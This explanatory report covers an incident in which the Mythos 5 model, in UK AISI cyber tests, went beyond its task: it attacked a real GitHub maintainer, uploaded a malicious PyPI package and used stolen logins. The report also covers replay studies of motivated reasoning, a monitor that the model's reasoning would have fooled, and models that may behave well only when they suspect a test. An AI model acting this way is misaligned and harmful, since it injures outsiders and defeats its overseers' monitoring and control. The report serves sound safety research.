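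In an earlier test, the same model, Mythos 5, carried out an attack that nobody tried to stop. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library that doesn't require a person to approve each upload. Anthropic reported in September that fifteen real systems installed the package and that the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Two incidents are too few for a firm comparison, but they fit the view that the model was much better at technical work than at dealing with people who resist.

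The July runs also bear on Karnofsky's assumption that AI copies would work together. One Mythos 5 agent left messages and login details on GitHub for other agents attempting the same task. Two more Mythos 5 agents and one GPT-5.6 Sol agent found its workspace. According to Obsolete, the first agent could easily have shut them out but wrote rules for sharing instead. A fourth Mythos 5 agent noticed that it could block the others by using up a shared allowance at the right moment. The agents cooperated without anyone arranging it, but running on the same model did not ensure that they would cooperate reliably.

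### Telling the model that its target was real

The agent's reasoning was inconsistent about whether the situation was real. It called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them. But at one point it wrote "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine", and carried on.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode offline for AISI to test whether better information would have stopped the agent (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). During long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code and added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program imitated responses from GitHub and other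 services. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would cause harm.

Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it still carried out, attempted or prepared an attack in all 25 trials.

The researchers then added a section to the model's own summary that explicitly told it not to attack. The model continued the attack in only 3 of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 per cent, but it is clearly much lower than before. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an order would normally appear in the user's or developer's instructions instead, so it might carry more weight in ordinary use.

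A direct order thus usually changed the model's actions, whereas information about the target changed what it said. This is partly reassuring because people can give orders, but they have to think of them in advance. AISI had not foreseen that an agent looking for data in a simulated network would start deceiving strangers, so the people in charge also lacked foresight in an unfamiliar situation.

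When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying he was not. It pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep one. Sometimes it argued that a test must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of the test. It also cited the date, 2026, as a sign that everything was artificial. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue.

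Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions helped them finish a task. Their evidence for this cause is only indirect, and much of their analysis relies on the model's account of its thinking, which may be inaccurate.

An AI that believes whatever suits its current plan would be a poor judge of when to attempt a takeover. Carlsmith's analysis assumes an AI that estimates its chances reasonably well, whereas Mythos 5 spent more than a day attacking the wrong project. But bad reasoning can also help an AI go unnoticed. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning would have led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. This would have required no cunning, just as Sable needed none to get past the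 overnight alarms.

### Anthropic's assessment

Anthropic studied the July runs separately and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as AISI's study. It replayed the most serious run from a chosen point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The attack was therefore not a one-off, at least once the model had reached that point.

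Anthropic judged that the model had shown severe overreach and dishonesty, Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the company said its own systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but that the underlying failures were not necessarily specific to cybersecurity.

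In Anthropic's replays of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 continued despite moderately strong signs that it was on the real internet but stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. In AISI's replays, even plain statements that the maintainer was real did not stop it. The situations were different, and in AISI's the agent had already chosen its target and was about to submit the code.

### Would other models do the same?

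Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had a cybersecurity task with a clearly permitted target and was told in a summary that earlier attempts had failed. The researchers recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the reason it usually gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
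|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

For the three models that mostly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to open an account, a low score may reflect a lack of skill. GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8 also often ran out of room for its long reasoning before a trial ended, so its figure could be too low.

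The low scores of Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret for another reason. These models often suspected that researchers were testing them, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of trials. Their low scores may therefore reflect an ability to recognise tests rather than better behaviour. An AI that behaved well only when it detected a test would have some of the skill needed to deceive its examiners, though these results don't show that any model did so deliberately. GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite difficulty. It stated in 89 per cent of its trials that the responses it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently against people it believed were real.

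### A small goal and mild opposition

The agent in July was trying to get one piece of data from a practice network to finish a task AISI had set. AISI found no attempt by any agent to break out of the secure environment or attack AISI's own systems. A takeover would involve holding on to power after people had noticed, which the agent never had to attempt. Its opponents on GitHub, a student and a maintainer, could not shut it down. AISI could, and did so as soon as it understood what was happening.

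Afterwards, AISI searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring of each run, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI is now better prepared for an agent that tries the same thing, but the maintainers of most public software still have to rely largely on their own judgement.
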